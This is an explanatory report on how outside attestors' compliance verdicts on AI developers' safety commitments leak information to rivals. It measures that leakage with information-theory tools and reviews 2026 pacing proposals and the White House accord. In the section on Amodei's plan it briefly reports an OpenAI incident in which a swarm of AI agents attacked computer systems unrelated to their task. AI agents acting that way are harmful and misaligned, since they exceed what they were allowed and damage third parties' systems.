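# How much a compliance verdict leaks about an AI developer's capabilities and plans

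## What a compliance verdict is and who reads it

A compliance verdict is a statement by an outside party, called the attestor, on whether an AI developer kept a safety commitment. The attestor sees the developer's secrets, such as unreleased models, test results and security arrangements, and reports on compliance without passing them on. Financial auditors and arms inspectors do similar work. The idea became a practical concern in AI in 2026, when leading developers began to talk openly about slowing down together but had no way to check whether the others had slowed down.

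Customers, regulators and the public may all read a verdict. The most important reader here is a rival, meaning another developer, or a state behind one, that could exploit what it learns. A rival can narrow its estimate of what the developer has built even from the single word "pass". A report's leakage is the amount by which it improves a rival's knowledge of a secret.

### Why rivals need checking

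On 28 July 2026, employees of the largest AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. More than 1,200 staff of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The newsletter thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the count at 1,224 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text. The signatories acknowledged that no company can realistically slow down alone, a predicament that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared to the prisoner's dilemma.

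Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, would each rather see both slow down than see both race. Each does best if it races while the other slows, and worst if it slows alone. Whatever each expects the other to do, racing is the better choice, so both race. Exchanging promises does not change these incentives, but the prospect of discovery can. If Birch would notice a breach and start racing again, Alder has a reason to keep its word. But Birch cannot notice much, because training runs take place in private data centres and a finished model may stay inside the company for months before anyone outside can try it.

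Alder and Birch have good reason not to show each other their evidence of compliance, because that evidence is largely what they are competing over. To prove that its best model stays under some limit, Alder would have to give Birch the model or its test results. To prove that it guards its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who copies them run it), Alder would have to describe its defences to a company with a motive to get past them. The law also limits direct dealing between competitors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some of the most useful forms of coordination between companies are legally challenging and will need government support.

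An attestor solves part of the problem because it looks at everything and the rival reads only its conclusion. How much the rival can still work out from that depends on what the developer promised and how the attestor reports.

### Sixteen levels and one threshold

Suppose that the strongest model each developer has in house, released or not, sits on one of 16 levels of capability, with level 1 the weakest. Alder knows its own level. Birch does not, and to begin with it considers all 16 equally likely, so a blind guess is right one time in 16. Both have promised not to train a model above level 8. One attestor tests the models of both developers and reports a pass for levels 1 to 8 and a fail for levels 9 to 16. The threshold lies between 8 and 9, and a developer that crosses it has broken its promise. (Under other commitments, crossing a threshold merely brings a duty into force, and the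 scale may measure computing power or risk instead of capability.)

The example uses 16 levels because four yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining levels, are enough to identify any one of them. The answer to each question carries one bit of information, so Alder's secret amounts to four bits, and leakage can be measured in bits. The example simplifies a lot. A real model may be strong at programming and weak at biology, so a single scale can't capture its capability. A real rival would have used Alder's released products and would start from a much better guess than one in 16. The attestor in the example makes no mistakes, but a real one will sometimes raise a false alarm by reporting a fail for a developer that complied.

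Alder's promise to stay at or below level 8 is a capability limit, a promise not to build or train beyond a threshold. Developers also make conduct commitments, which apply whatever the model can do, such as keeping the weights on machines from which no single employee can copy them. A developer with a conditional commitment promises to apply a safeguard once it reaches a threshold, such as filters against requests for help with biological weapons on any model at level 6 or above.

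The same verdict gives Birch different information depending on which promise it covers. If Alder passes on the capability limit, Birch can rule out levels 9 to 16. If Alder passes on guarding its weights, Birch can't rule out any of the 16 levels. If Alder passes on the filters, it may be below level 6, or it may be at level 6 or higher with the filters running. If Alder fails on the filters, Birch learns that Alder has a model at level 6 or higher and that the filters are missing.

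The attestor also chooses the report's format. A binary report has two possible values, pass or fail. A graded report has three or more possible values, or includes a number or reasons, as in "pass, within one level of the limit." A delayed report appears a fixed time after the conduct it covers and often pools several checks. For example, the attestor might publish one verdict each January on the four quarters of the previous year. A delayed report can be either binary or graded.

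### Where information gets out

The most obvious source of leakage is the verdict's result, but its date, its repetition, the threshold chosen, and the list of commitments in scope can also leak information.

A verdict's date can reveal information when tests don't follow a fixed schedule. If the attestor tests Alder whenever Alder finishes a training run, and a verdict is dated 3 March, Birch can conclude from the date alone that a run ended shortly before. Testing on fixed days removes that clue.

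A series of verdicts reveals more than a single one. Suppose Alder passes in January, April and July and fails in October. From the October failure alone, Birch would know only that Alder is somewhere from level 9 to 16. But Birch also knows that Alder was at level 8 or lower in July, so Alder is probably at 9 or 10 unless it jumped several levels in a quarter. Birch can also tell that Alder rose above level 8 between July and October. Quarterly testing already exists in commercial assurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the certifier AIUC that includes retesting AI agents every quarter.

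The threshold affects leakage in two ways. First, a pass reveals more when the limit is lower. With a limit of 15, a pass would have ruled out only one level, whereas with a limit of 2 it would have left Birch with only two candidates. Second, negotiations over the limit can reveal information. If Alder held out for a limit of 12 when everyone else proposed 8, Birch has grounds to suspect that Alder was already past 8 or expected to be soon.

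Suppose the attestor includes a conditional commitment in a report's scope only once it applies. Alder's spring report covers only the security of its weights, and its autumn report adds the level-6 filters. Birch can infer from the scope alone that Alder reached level 6 between the two reports.

Leaks can reveal Alder's capabilities, meaning what its models can do, or its plans, meaning what it will train or release and when. The October fail reveals capability. If developers need a recent pass before a launch, and Alder asks for a check out of cycle, the request reveals plans, because Birch can expect a launch and may hurry its own. Delaying a report protects plans rather well, since Birch can do little with Alder's launch date after the launch. Delay protects capability less evenly. A pass is out of date within months as the developer keeps working, but a fail is still good evidence a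 year later, since developers seldom lose an ability they have built.

### Reporting under the 2026 proposals and the White House accord

The plan in Amodei's September essay centres on an attestor. He gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as AI systems did more of the work of building their successors. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. His plan has three steps. First, each leading developer gives embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that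 proves possible.

Amodei calls the evaluators the key step for making any commitment on pace verifiable, and he immediately committed Anthropic to having them, without waiting for others. In his outline, the evaluators verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training methods are aligned, meaning the models pursue the aims their developers intend. The outline therefore settles what the evaluators see and check, but it doesn't specify the form of a verdict or which rivals would receive it. Limits agreed between competitors would hold only if each had some reason to believe the others.

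Two months later, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law based on five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits, meant to stop AI from taking over all the work of building its successors, and would pace the frontier more generally. Risk assessments, audits and evaluator access concern a developer's conduct. A speed limit is closer to a capability limit with a moving threshold. Verdicts on it could leak much more, because each pass would reveal an upper limit on how far the developer had advanced since the last check.

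Between the two essays, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the two-page text clause by clause. Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team makes sure the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign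 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems reported.

All four layers of the accord are commitments about conduct. None sets a capability level that a developer promises not to exceed, so a rival told only that a company had passed would learn next to nothing about how strong its models are. A rival would learn more from an auditor's full report, because the audited controls include capability monitoring, but the only recipient named for any report is the company's own board committee. The stated aim is to give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence", and the text neither requires publication nor provides for showing one signatory that another has complied. If companies follow the accord exactly as written, their rivals will learn almost nothing from it and get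 almost no assurance that they are complying.

A company that falls short also faces no penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism among the announcements. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to work out standards, and acknowledged that the measures might one day become law.

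The accord had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and its AI task force. By 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal monitoring team, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. (Stan's list of companies has SpaceX where the September reports had xAI; Elon Musk leads both.)

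A shared deadline limits leakage, because when six companies must all hire an auditor by the same day, the hiring reveals little about any one of them. The roadmaps are riskier. A developer that announces when it expects to have a given control ready may also reveal when it expects to need it, which would leak its plans before any auditor starts work. The auditors also have no deadline to finish. If the companies publish their first results at all, they will do so at different times, and rivals may wonder why one audit took three months and another nine.

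In November, Desai identified a further gap in the accord: it does not specify who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through audits of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who qualifies, but the gap is there in the text. Her example is an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. She proposes that reports clearly set out their scope, limitations and material findings. Such a graded report is more useful to a customer or regulator than a bare pass, but if it is public, Birch can also see the scope and findings.

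## Information theory: what one pass or fail reveals

Information theory offers several ways to measure how much Birch learns from a report about Alder. The simplest starts from the surprise of an answer, which is log₂(1/p) bits if Birch gave that answer probability p beforehand. An answer with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, one with probability 1/16 carries 4 bits, and one Birch was already certain of carries none.

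Entropy measures how uncertain Birch is about the secret before reading anything. It is the average surprise over all possible answers, weighted by their probabilities: H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)), where X is the secret and the sum runs over its possible values. For 16 equally likely levels, the entropy is 4 bits.

Mutual information is how much that uncertainty falls, on average, when Birch reads the report: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where Y is the report and H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides on software security, applies the measure to programs that read a secret and produce a public output. When the secret fully determines the output, the mutual information equals the output's entropy. The same is true of an attestor that makes no mistakes, so the average leakage depends only on how likely a pass is.

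### The 16 levels in bits

When the limit is level 8, the median of the scale, a pass and a fail are equally likely. Either result reveals 1 bit and cuts the list of candidates from 16 to 8. The average leakage is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for any two-valued report.

If the limit moves to level 15, only the top level breaks it. Alder passes with probability 15/16, and a pass carries only log₂(16/15), or 0.09 bits, because Birch expected it and can rule out just one level. A fail has probability 1/16 and carries 4 bits, because it identifies Alder's level exactly. The average is 15/16 × 0.09 + 1/16 × 4, or 0.34 bits. Limits between the earlier one and 15 give intermediate averages, such as 0.81 bits for a limit of 12 and 0.54 bits for a limit of 14.

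A graded report that places Alder in one of four quarters of the scale (levels 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and so on) leaks 2 bits whichever quarter it is, and leaves Birch with four possible levels.

On these figures, two developers worried about leakage should set a limit that almost nobody will break, because the average leak at level 15 is about a third of the leak at the median. But of the two limits, level 15 is the only one at which a one-word verdict can reveal Alder's whole secret.

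### Why the average can mislead

In 2009 the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith argued that the average number of bits leaked is a poor guide to whether someone can guess a secret (Aarhus University reproduces his argument). He compared two programs that read a secret number. The first prints the whole number if it is a multiple of eight and otherwise prints 1. For a 64-bit number, his formulas give an average leak of 8.17 bits, yet one time in eight the reader learns the whole number. The second program always prints the last 9 bits. It leaks more on average, 9 bits, but the reader's chance of guessing the full number is still only one in 2⁵⁵.

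Smith proposed measuring vulnerability instead, which is the chance that an adversary's single best guess at the secret is correct. Min-entropy expresses vulnerability V in bits, as log₂(1/V). Min-entropy leakage is how much min-entropy falls when the adversary sees the output, where the vulnerability after seeing it is averaged over the possible outputs. By this measure, the program that sometimes prints everything leaks about 61 bits and the other leaks 9.

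If all secrets are equally likely and the test makes no errors, min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the number of possible answers. A pass-or-fail verdict on Alder therefore leaks exactly 1 bit wherever the limit is set, as long as both answers are possible. With a limit of 15, Birch has a one-in-15 chance of guessing Alder's level after a pass and is certain of it after a fail. Weighted by the probability of each verdict, Birch's overall chance of naming the level is one in eight, the same as with a limit of 8.

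The two measures can rank reports in opposite orders. Suppose the attestor reports a bare pass for developers that comply but names the level of any that fail, which is a natural policy, since a failure seems to call for reasons. With a limit of 14, the possible answers are pass, fail at 15 and fail at 16. The average leakage is 0.67 bits, which is less than for a plain verdict at the median, but the min-entropy leakage is 1.58 bits, which is more than for that verdict.

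Min-entropy leakage is still an average, but a developer about to receive a fail needs to know what that fail reveals. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that averaging over outputs can severely underestimate the risk from rare but revealing ones, and *Privacy Mechanism Design based on Empirical Distributions* (2025) makes the same criticism. Both use pointwise maximal leakage, which scores each answer separately. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the logarithm of the largest factor by which one answer can raise the chance of correctly guessing any feature of the secret. Calculating it means finding the value of the secret whose probability rose by the largest factor. For an error-free verdict, it equals the surprise of the answer, so the 0.09 bits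 for a pass and 4 bits for a fail at level 15 are also the worst-case figures for those two answers.

False alarms make a fail reveal less about Alder. Suppose the attestor catches every breach of the level-15 limit but also wrongly fails one in ten compliant developers. The chance of a fail rises from 6% to 16%, and most fails are now mistakes. After a fail, Birch can put only a 40% chance on level 16, and the worst-case leakage drops from 4 bits to 2.7. The drawback is that one in ten compliant developers is publicly accused of cheating.

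### What a guess is worth to the rival

Birch may only need to guess Alder's level to within one, or to know whether Alder is ahead. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) uses a more general measure that covers these cases. A gain function g(w, x) states how much the adversary gains from acting on guess w when the truth is x. Before the report, the adversary picks the guess with the highest expected gain. After the report, it picks again using what it has learned. Gain-function leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of the second expected gain to the first. Min-entropy leakage is the special case in which only an exact guess yields a gain.

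The table shows this calculation for three aims Birch might have. The last column assumes that Birch is at level 8 and wants to know whether Alder is above that level. The percentages are Birch's chances of being right, averaged over the possible answers.

| Report | Average leakage (bits) | Most revealing answer (bits) | Exact level | Within one level | Above level 8 or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
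| None | 0 | 0 | 6% | 19% | 50% |
| Pass or fail, limit 8 | 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 100% |
| Pass or fail, limit 15 | 0.34 | 4 | 12.5% | 25% | 56% |
| Pass, or fail with level named, limit 14 | 0.67 | 4 | 19% | 31% | 62.5% |
| Quarter of the scale | 2 | 2 | 25% | 75% | 100% |

Limits of 8 and 15 are equally bad for Alder if Birch wants to know Alder's exact level, but 15 is far better for Alder if Birch wants to know who is ahead. A rival deciding whether to speed up probably cares more about who is ahead, so the median limit, 8, is more dangerous in a race, even though its most revealing verdict reveals much less than 15's.

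A state behind Birch might use a different gain function. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), avoiding leaks that create serious security risks has historically been politically crucial for international verification, while avoiding leaks of trade secrets has mattered less. Such a state would assign a high gain to a clue about a military capability and a low gain to a clue about a product launch.

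Alder can limit the damage even though it cannot know what Birch is after. Alvim and colleagues cite the Miracle Theorem, which implies that a report with two possible answers can at most double an adversary's expected gain on average. This holds whatever the adversary believed beforehand and whatever it wants, as long as gains are never negative. A report with four answers can at most quadruple the expected gain. The median limit reaches the twofold ceiling in all three columns of the table.

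However, the importance of a doubling depends on the starting point. Going from 6% to 12.5% still leaves Birch wrong seven times out of eight, while going from 50% to 100% makes it certain to be right. Alvim and colleagues therefore also measure the difference between the two expected gains, which can be expressed in money. If a correct call on who is ahead were worth $100 million to Birch, a verdict at the median would be worth $50 million and one at level 15 about $6 million. They suggest, roughly, that a leak matters only if both the ratio and the difference are large.

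### Capability limits, conduct commitments and conditional commitments

All the figures so far are for a capability limit, where the verdict depends only on Alder's capability level. A pass gives an upper bound on that level but no lower bound.

For a conduct commitment, the attestor checks a practice, such as how Alder guards its weights, rather than capability. Suppose nine in ten developers comply, and this proportion is the same at every level of capability. The verdict then provides an average of 0.47 bits of information about Alder's security and none about its capability, whether Alder passes or fails.

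The result changes if compliance varies with capability. Perhaps the most advanced developers are in the greatest hurry and skip precautions, so that 95% of those at levels 1 to 8 guard their weights properly but only 75% of those at levels 9 to 16 do. The verdict then leaks only 0.06 bits about capability on average, but a fail raises Birch's estimate of the chance that Alder is in the upper half from 50% to 83%, while a pass lowers it only to 44%. The link could equally run the other way, if the strongest developers have the most to protect and the most money to spend on protecting it. Birch needs to know the direction of the link to learn about Alder's capability from the verdict, and it may not know, because there are only a handful of leading developers to learn from.

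How much a pass on a conditional commitment reveals depends heavily on how the attestor words the report. A developer that promises to run filters from level 6 upwards passes by default below that level. If Birch is sure that everyone keeps this promise, it expects a pass from Alder at any level, and a bare pass reveals nothing. If the attestor instead writes either "pass, filters examined" or "pass, not applicable", the first wording places Alder at levels 6 to 16 and carries 0.54 bits, while the second places it at levels 1 to 5 and carries 1.68 bits. The average leak rises from zero to 0.90 bits, nearly as much as from a capability limit at the median, even though the promise doesn't limit capability.

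The bare pass reveals a little about Alder's level if some developers break the promise. If one in ten developers at level 6 or above neglects its filters, a pass lowers Birch's estimate of the chance that Alder has reached level 6 from 69% to 66%, which is too small a change to act on.

For conditional commitments, then, the clear statement of scope that Desai recommends is also what gives the level away.

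### Whether every useful verdict leaks

In a well-known result in privacy research, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved, under certain assumptions, that no useful release of data can prevent disclosure to a reader who may have any kind of background knowledge. This seems to imply that Alder can't succeed. In their example, as Saeidian and colleagues retell it, a reader knows that Terry Gross, the radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Once somebody publishes average heights by nationality, that reader knows Gross's exact height, whether or not anyone measured her.

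Birch could be in the same position. Suppose it has heard from a former employee that Alder won't pay for properly guarded machines until it has a model at level 10. When Alder passes the weight security check, Birch learns that Alder has reached level 10, even though the attestor looked only at locks and access logs. The attestor couldn't have prevented this by wording the verdict differently, since it can't know what Birch has heard.

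A verdict can be useful without leaking capability. It must reveal something about Alder's conduct, because Birch would get no assurance from a pass that Alder would receive however it behaved. But it reveals something about capability only if Birch believes that conduct and capability are related. Alvim and colleagues prove a bound for cases where a report is computed from one secret and the adversary wants to learn another. However the two secrets are related, the report cannot leak more about the second than the most it could leak about the first. A verdict on weight security can therefore reveal at most as much about capability as a verdict on a capability limit, and Alder can push the leak towards zero by guarding its weights in the same way at every capability level. Alder cannot do this under a capability limit, because the conduct that the attestor checks is the capability itself.

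Replacing the attestor with cryptography would not change this. Secure computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another, but *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) points out that the public result inevitably leaks something about those inputs. The same is true of zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the evidence. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (2022) gives the example of two people who compute their average salary. Each can double the average and subtract their own salary to find the other's. A joint verdict on Alder and Birch leaks information in the same way. If the attestor announces only that at least one of them broke its promise, and Birch kept its own, Birch learns that Alder broke its promise.

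Because of the impossibility result, Saeidian and colleagues don't try to hide everything about a secret, only the features that are hard to guess in advance. They prove that if no answer leaks more than some number of bits, then no answer can disclose with certainty a feature whose min-entropy is higher than that number. A verdict at the median leaks 1 bit whether it is a pass or a fail. It discloses whether Alder is above level 8, a 1-bit question that the agreement exists to answer, but it can't disclose Alder's exact level, which has 4 bits of min-entropy. With the threshold at level 15, the guarantee no longer protects the exact level, because a fail leaks all 4 bits.

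### What the rival already believes

That guarantee covers every reader who starts out thinking each level is possible, but a real rival will already have ruled out many levels. Suppose Alder's public models show that it has reached at least level 7, and Birch considers levels 7 to 16 equally likely. A verdict at level 8 then leaks 0.72 bits on average, down from 1. But a pass now leaks 2.3 bits instead of 1, because it leaves only levels 7 and 8, and Birch has an even chance of guessing the right one. If Birch had already narrowed Alder down to level 8 or 9, either verdict at level 8 would reveal Alder's exact level.

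Strong beliefs can also make a verdict almost worthless. Alvim and colleagues describe a test that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 7% of healthy people, in a population where one person in 125 has cancer. Even after a positive result, the chance of cancer is only about 9%, so the best single guess is still "no cancer" and the min-entropy leakage is zero. A rival convinced that Alder is far behind would similarly disregard a fail from an attestor prone to false alarms. This zero is not very reassuring, because the same test leaks 0.87 bits under a gain function that rewards spotting the rare case. A rival that fears being overtaken more than overreacting has that sort of gain function.

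A surprising answer can even leave Birch less certain than before. Suppose Birch gives a 7/8 chance to level 8 and 1/16 each to levels 9 and 10, and Alder fails at the level-8 limit. Birch now gives levels 9 and 10 a 1/2 chance each, so its entropy has risen from 0.67 bits to 1. Subtracting the new entropy from the old gives a leakage of minus 0.33 bits, although Birch has learned something important. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) discusses a case with the same numbers. It attributes the problem to using the adversary's belief both to choose its guess and to score it, and proposes scoring both the old and new guesses against the best knowledge now available. By that standard, Birch's old guess of level 8 had no chance of being right and its new guess has an even chance, so the leakage is positive.

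Birch's trust in the agreement is a prior belief. If Birch thinks there is a 95% chance that Alder will keep to the level-8 limit, a pass carries only 0.07 bits, because Birch learned most of what it knows about Alder's ceiling when Alder made the promise. A fail carries 4.3 bits, more than the 4 bits needed to identify Alder's level when all 16 looked equally likely. When rivals trust an agreement, complying developers therefore reveal almost nothing by passing, but a fail carries far more information, even if it is a false alarm.

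## Information theory: repeated checks, dates and scope

An agreement that lasts for years produces dozens of verdicts, and Birch can keep all of them. Even if each verdict leaks at most one bit, together they can reveal Alder's level almost exactly. How quickly that happens depends on who picks the thresholds and when the attestor checks.

### Several thresholds on one day

Suppose Alder is at level 11 and Birch can ask the attestor any yes-or-no question about Alder's level, waiting for each answer before choosing the next question. Birch asks whether Alder is above level 8 (yes), above 12 (no), above 10 (yes) and above 11 (no). After four answers, only level 11 is left.

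No attestor would take questions from a rival like this, but an agreement can gradually lead to the same search. If the parties meet after every round to raise any limit that Alder has broken and lower any that it has met, each new limit depends on the previous answer, just as Birch's questions did.

A fixed list of thresholds leaks less than thresholds chosen adaptively. Someone above level 12 is also above levels 8 and 4, so most combinations of answers can't occur. Because n thresholds divide the scale into only n + 1 bands, they reveal at most log₂(n + 1) bits at any one moment. Four fixed thresholds give Birch at most 2.3 bits, compared with 4 bits for four adaptive ones. Birch would need 15 fixed thresholds to identify every level. A graded report with four bands leaks as much as three pass-or-fail verdicts published together.

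### Dating a crossing

Repeating an error-free test on the same day adds no information, but repeating it over several months does, because Alder's abilities change. If Alder never loses an ability, its verdicts on a single limit are a run of passes followed by a run of fails. Twelve monthly checks then have 13 possible outcomes and reveal at most 3.7 bits, all about when Alder crossed the limit. With four thresholds, the same twelve checks have 1,820 possible outcomes and reveal at most 10.8 bits. That is more than the 4 bits in Alder's current level because the record covers its level throughout the twelve months.

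Birch can turn a crossing date into an estimate of capability if it knows how fast developers advance. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark scores into a capabilities index. Epoch estimated, using data from 1 September 2026, that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Suppose the agreed limit is 165 points, roughly the trend line's value at the end of August 2026. Alder passes on 1 August and fails on 1 September, so it crossed the limit in August. A month's progress is about 1.2 points, so Alder is between 165 and about 166.2 on the day it fails. Less frequent checks leave a wider range. The last column below assumes that Alder was equally likely to cross at any time of year.

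| Time between checks | Alder's lead over the limit at its first fail | Extra bits about the crossing date, compared with a yearly check |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0 to 1.2 points | 3.6 |
| Three months | 0 to 3.5 points | 2 |
| Six months | 0 to 7 points | 1 |
| One year | 0 to 14 points | 0 |

For scale, 12.5 points separate OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. After a yearly check, Birch can't tell whether Alder is just past the limit or a generation of models beyond it. After a monthly check, its range for Alder is much narrower than Epoch AI's 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5, a model anyone could test.

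These figures assume that the attestor's test is exact, that the attestor publishes the result immediately, and that Alder advances steadily at the same rate as the public record. The assumption of steady progress is the weakest. In late 2024 the record rose 6 points in the roughly three months between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, when the trend would have given less than 4. A jump of that size in August could have left Alder close to 171. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 168 in mid-November 2026, but its 90% interval for the next record-setting model at that date runs from 164.5 to 174. A real rival would have to widen every range in the table to allow for this uncertainty.

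Delaying publication does little to make Birch's estimate less precise. If the attestor withholds the September fail until March, Birch adds seven points for the six months that have passed and still has a range of 1.2 points, provided the rate hasn't changed. Pooling the monthly checks into one published verdict for the whole year works better, because Birch then learns only what a yearly check would have revealed. This protection disappears if the annual report lists the monthly results.

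### Calendar checks and triggered checks

The date of a check can reveal more than its result. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to time an assessment: at the developer's discretion, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced at the evaluator's discretion. An unannounced date reveals as little about Alder as a fixed one if the evaluator picks it at random.

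Checks triggered by events leak the most. If a check follows every training run, and Birch thought that Alder's next run was equally likely to end in any week of the year, the date of the check reveals 5.7 bits about Alder's schedule. No result could reveal more than 4 bits about Alder's level. Withholding the result doesn't prevent the leak from the date. Charnock and colleagues list a bare statement that a review occurred as one disclosure option, but for a triggered check even that statement reveals that a run has finished. A gap is also informative, since eight months without a check would mean that Alder had finished no run in that time.

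Calendar checks could leave a dangerous model untested for weeks. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access for evaluators, targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes, and detailed public reports at least once a quarter. An attestor could follow that advice and still limit the leak by investigating immediately but publishing only on the quarterly date. If the report mentions the investigation but leaves out exact dates, Birch learns only the quarter in which the run ended, which is 2 bits instead of 5.7.

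### Changes in scope

If a new threshold appears only in Alder's report, it suggests that Alder is close to reaching it, much as the level-6 filters did when they first appeared in Alder's autumn report. If every developer's report gains the same threshold on a date set years in advance, Birch learns nothing from the addition. If the attestor adds it to all reports at short notice, Birch may conclude that some developer is getting close, but can't tell which one.

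How much a dropped commitment reveals depends on how often developers drop commitments for innocent reasons. Suppose Birch thinks there is a 10% chance that Alder has passed level 8, and Alder's next report no longer mentions the level-8 limit. If a developer past the limit would drop it 60% of the time and any other developer only 5% of the time, Birch's estimate rises to 57%. If other developers would drop it 30% of the time, perhaps because everybody rewrites their commitments every year, the estimate rises only to 18%.

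Developers seem to loosen commitments routinely. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, the documents that set out capability thresholds and what the developer will do when a model crosses one. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Because most changes loosen commitments, Birch should be slow to treat a loosened commitment as a sign of a breakthrough.

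The same study found that developers' own accounts of their revisions failed to fully identify 64% of material changes, and that they left out weakenings more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). The overall figure falls to 30% if a vague mention counts as disclosure. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model did the first round of coding and Zhu, who designed the coding rules, settled the doubtful cases. A rival can find an unannounced change by comparing the old and new texts line by line, but customers and journalists who read only the announcement will miss it.

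### What silence reveals

If a report is voluntary and Alder doesn't publish one, its silence can reveal information. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of sealed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as it likes but may not lie. If the seller claims a box has "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that it has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty. Economists call this unraveling. The best sellers disclose, which makes silence look worse and pushes the next best to disclose, until only the worst are silent.

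Voluntary disclosure could make a binary report as revealing as a graded one, through a process called unraveling. Suppose developers that pass at the level-8 limit may also publish their exact level, and customers and regulators prefer developers far below the limit. They would at first assume that a silent developer is an average passing one, at level 4.5, so developers at levels 1 to 4 gain by publishing. The remaining silent developers then average 6.5, so those at levels 5 and 6 publish too. Level 7 follows, leaving only level 8 silent. Every passing developer has now revealed all four bits, although the verdict itself revealed only one.

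Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal several facts, provided the buyer can detect concealment. If Birch doesn't know whether Alder has taken a test, Alder's silence may mean only that there is no result. A public list of who has been tested would rule out that explanation. In Milgrom's analysis, when the buyer can absorb only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Birch would have some reason to read a selective safety report the same way, since *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts that developers will be reluctant to publish stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards.

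In practice, many firms don't disclose their quality. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind full unraveling. Quality must have a single dimension, and sellers must know their own quality when buyers don't. Disclosure must be free, and competing sellers must not react strategically to one another. Buyers must value every improvement, want the same things and draw the right conclusion when a seller stays silent. Everyone must know the range of quality on offer.

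AI developers violate several of these. Disclosure is costly for them because it leaks information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) calls information proprietary if revealing it could change a firm's future earnings, and Alder's capability level qualifies. Dranove and Jin explain that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above some level of quality disclose, so Birch can't tell which of the silent developers is the worst. They also mention sellers who hold back a good result because they fear having to publish a worse one later. Alder might have the same worry about a quarterly grade.

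Alder's readers also want different things. A low capability score would please a regulator worried about dangerous models and disappoint an investor. In *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Philip Bond and Yao Zeng show that unraveling can fail when a firm dislikes risk and is unsure of its audience's preferences. Firms with extreme results keep quiet, and those in the middle disclose. If that describes AI developers, Alder's silence would suggest that its models are either very weak or very strong, but Birch could not tell which from the silence alone.

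Some readers also fail to draw the sceptical conclusion. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, but many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. A rival that has followed Alder for years has had plenty of feedback, but an ordinary customer probably hasn't.

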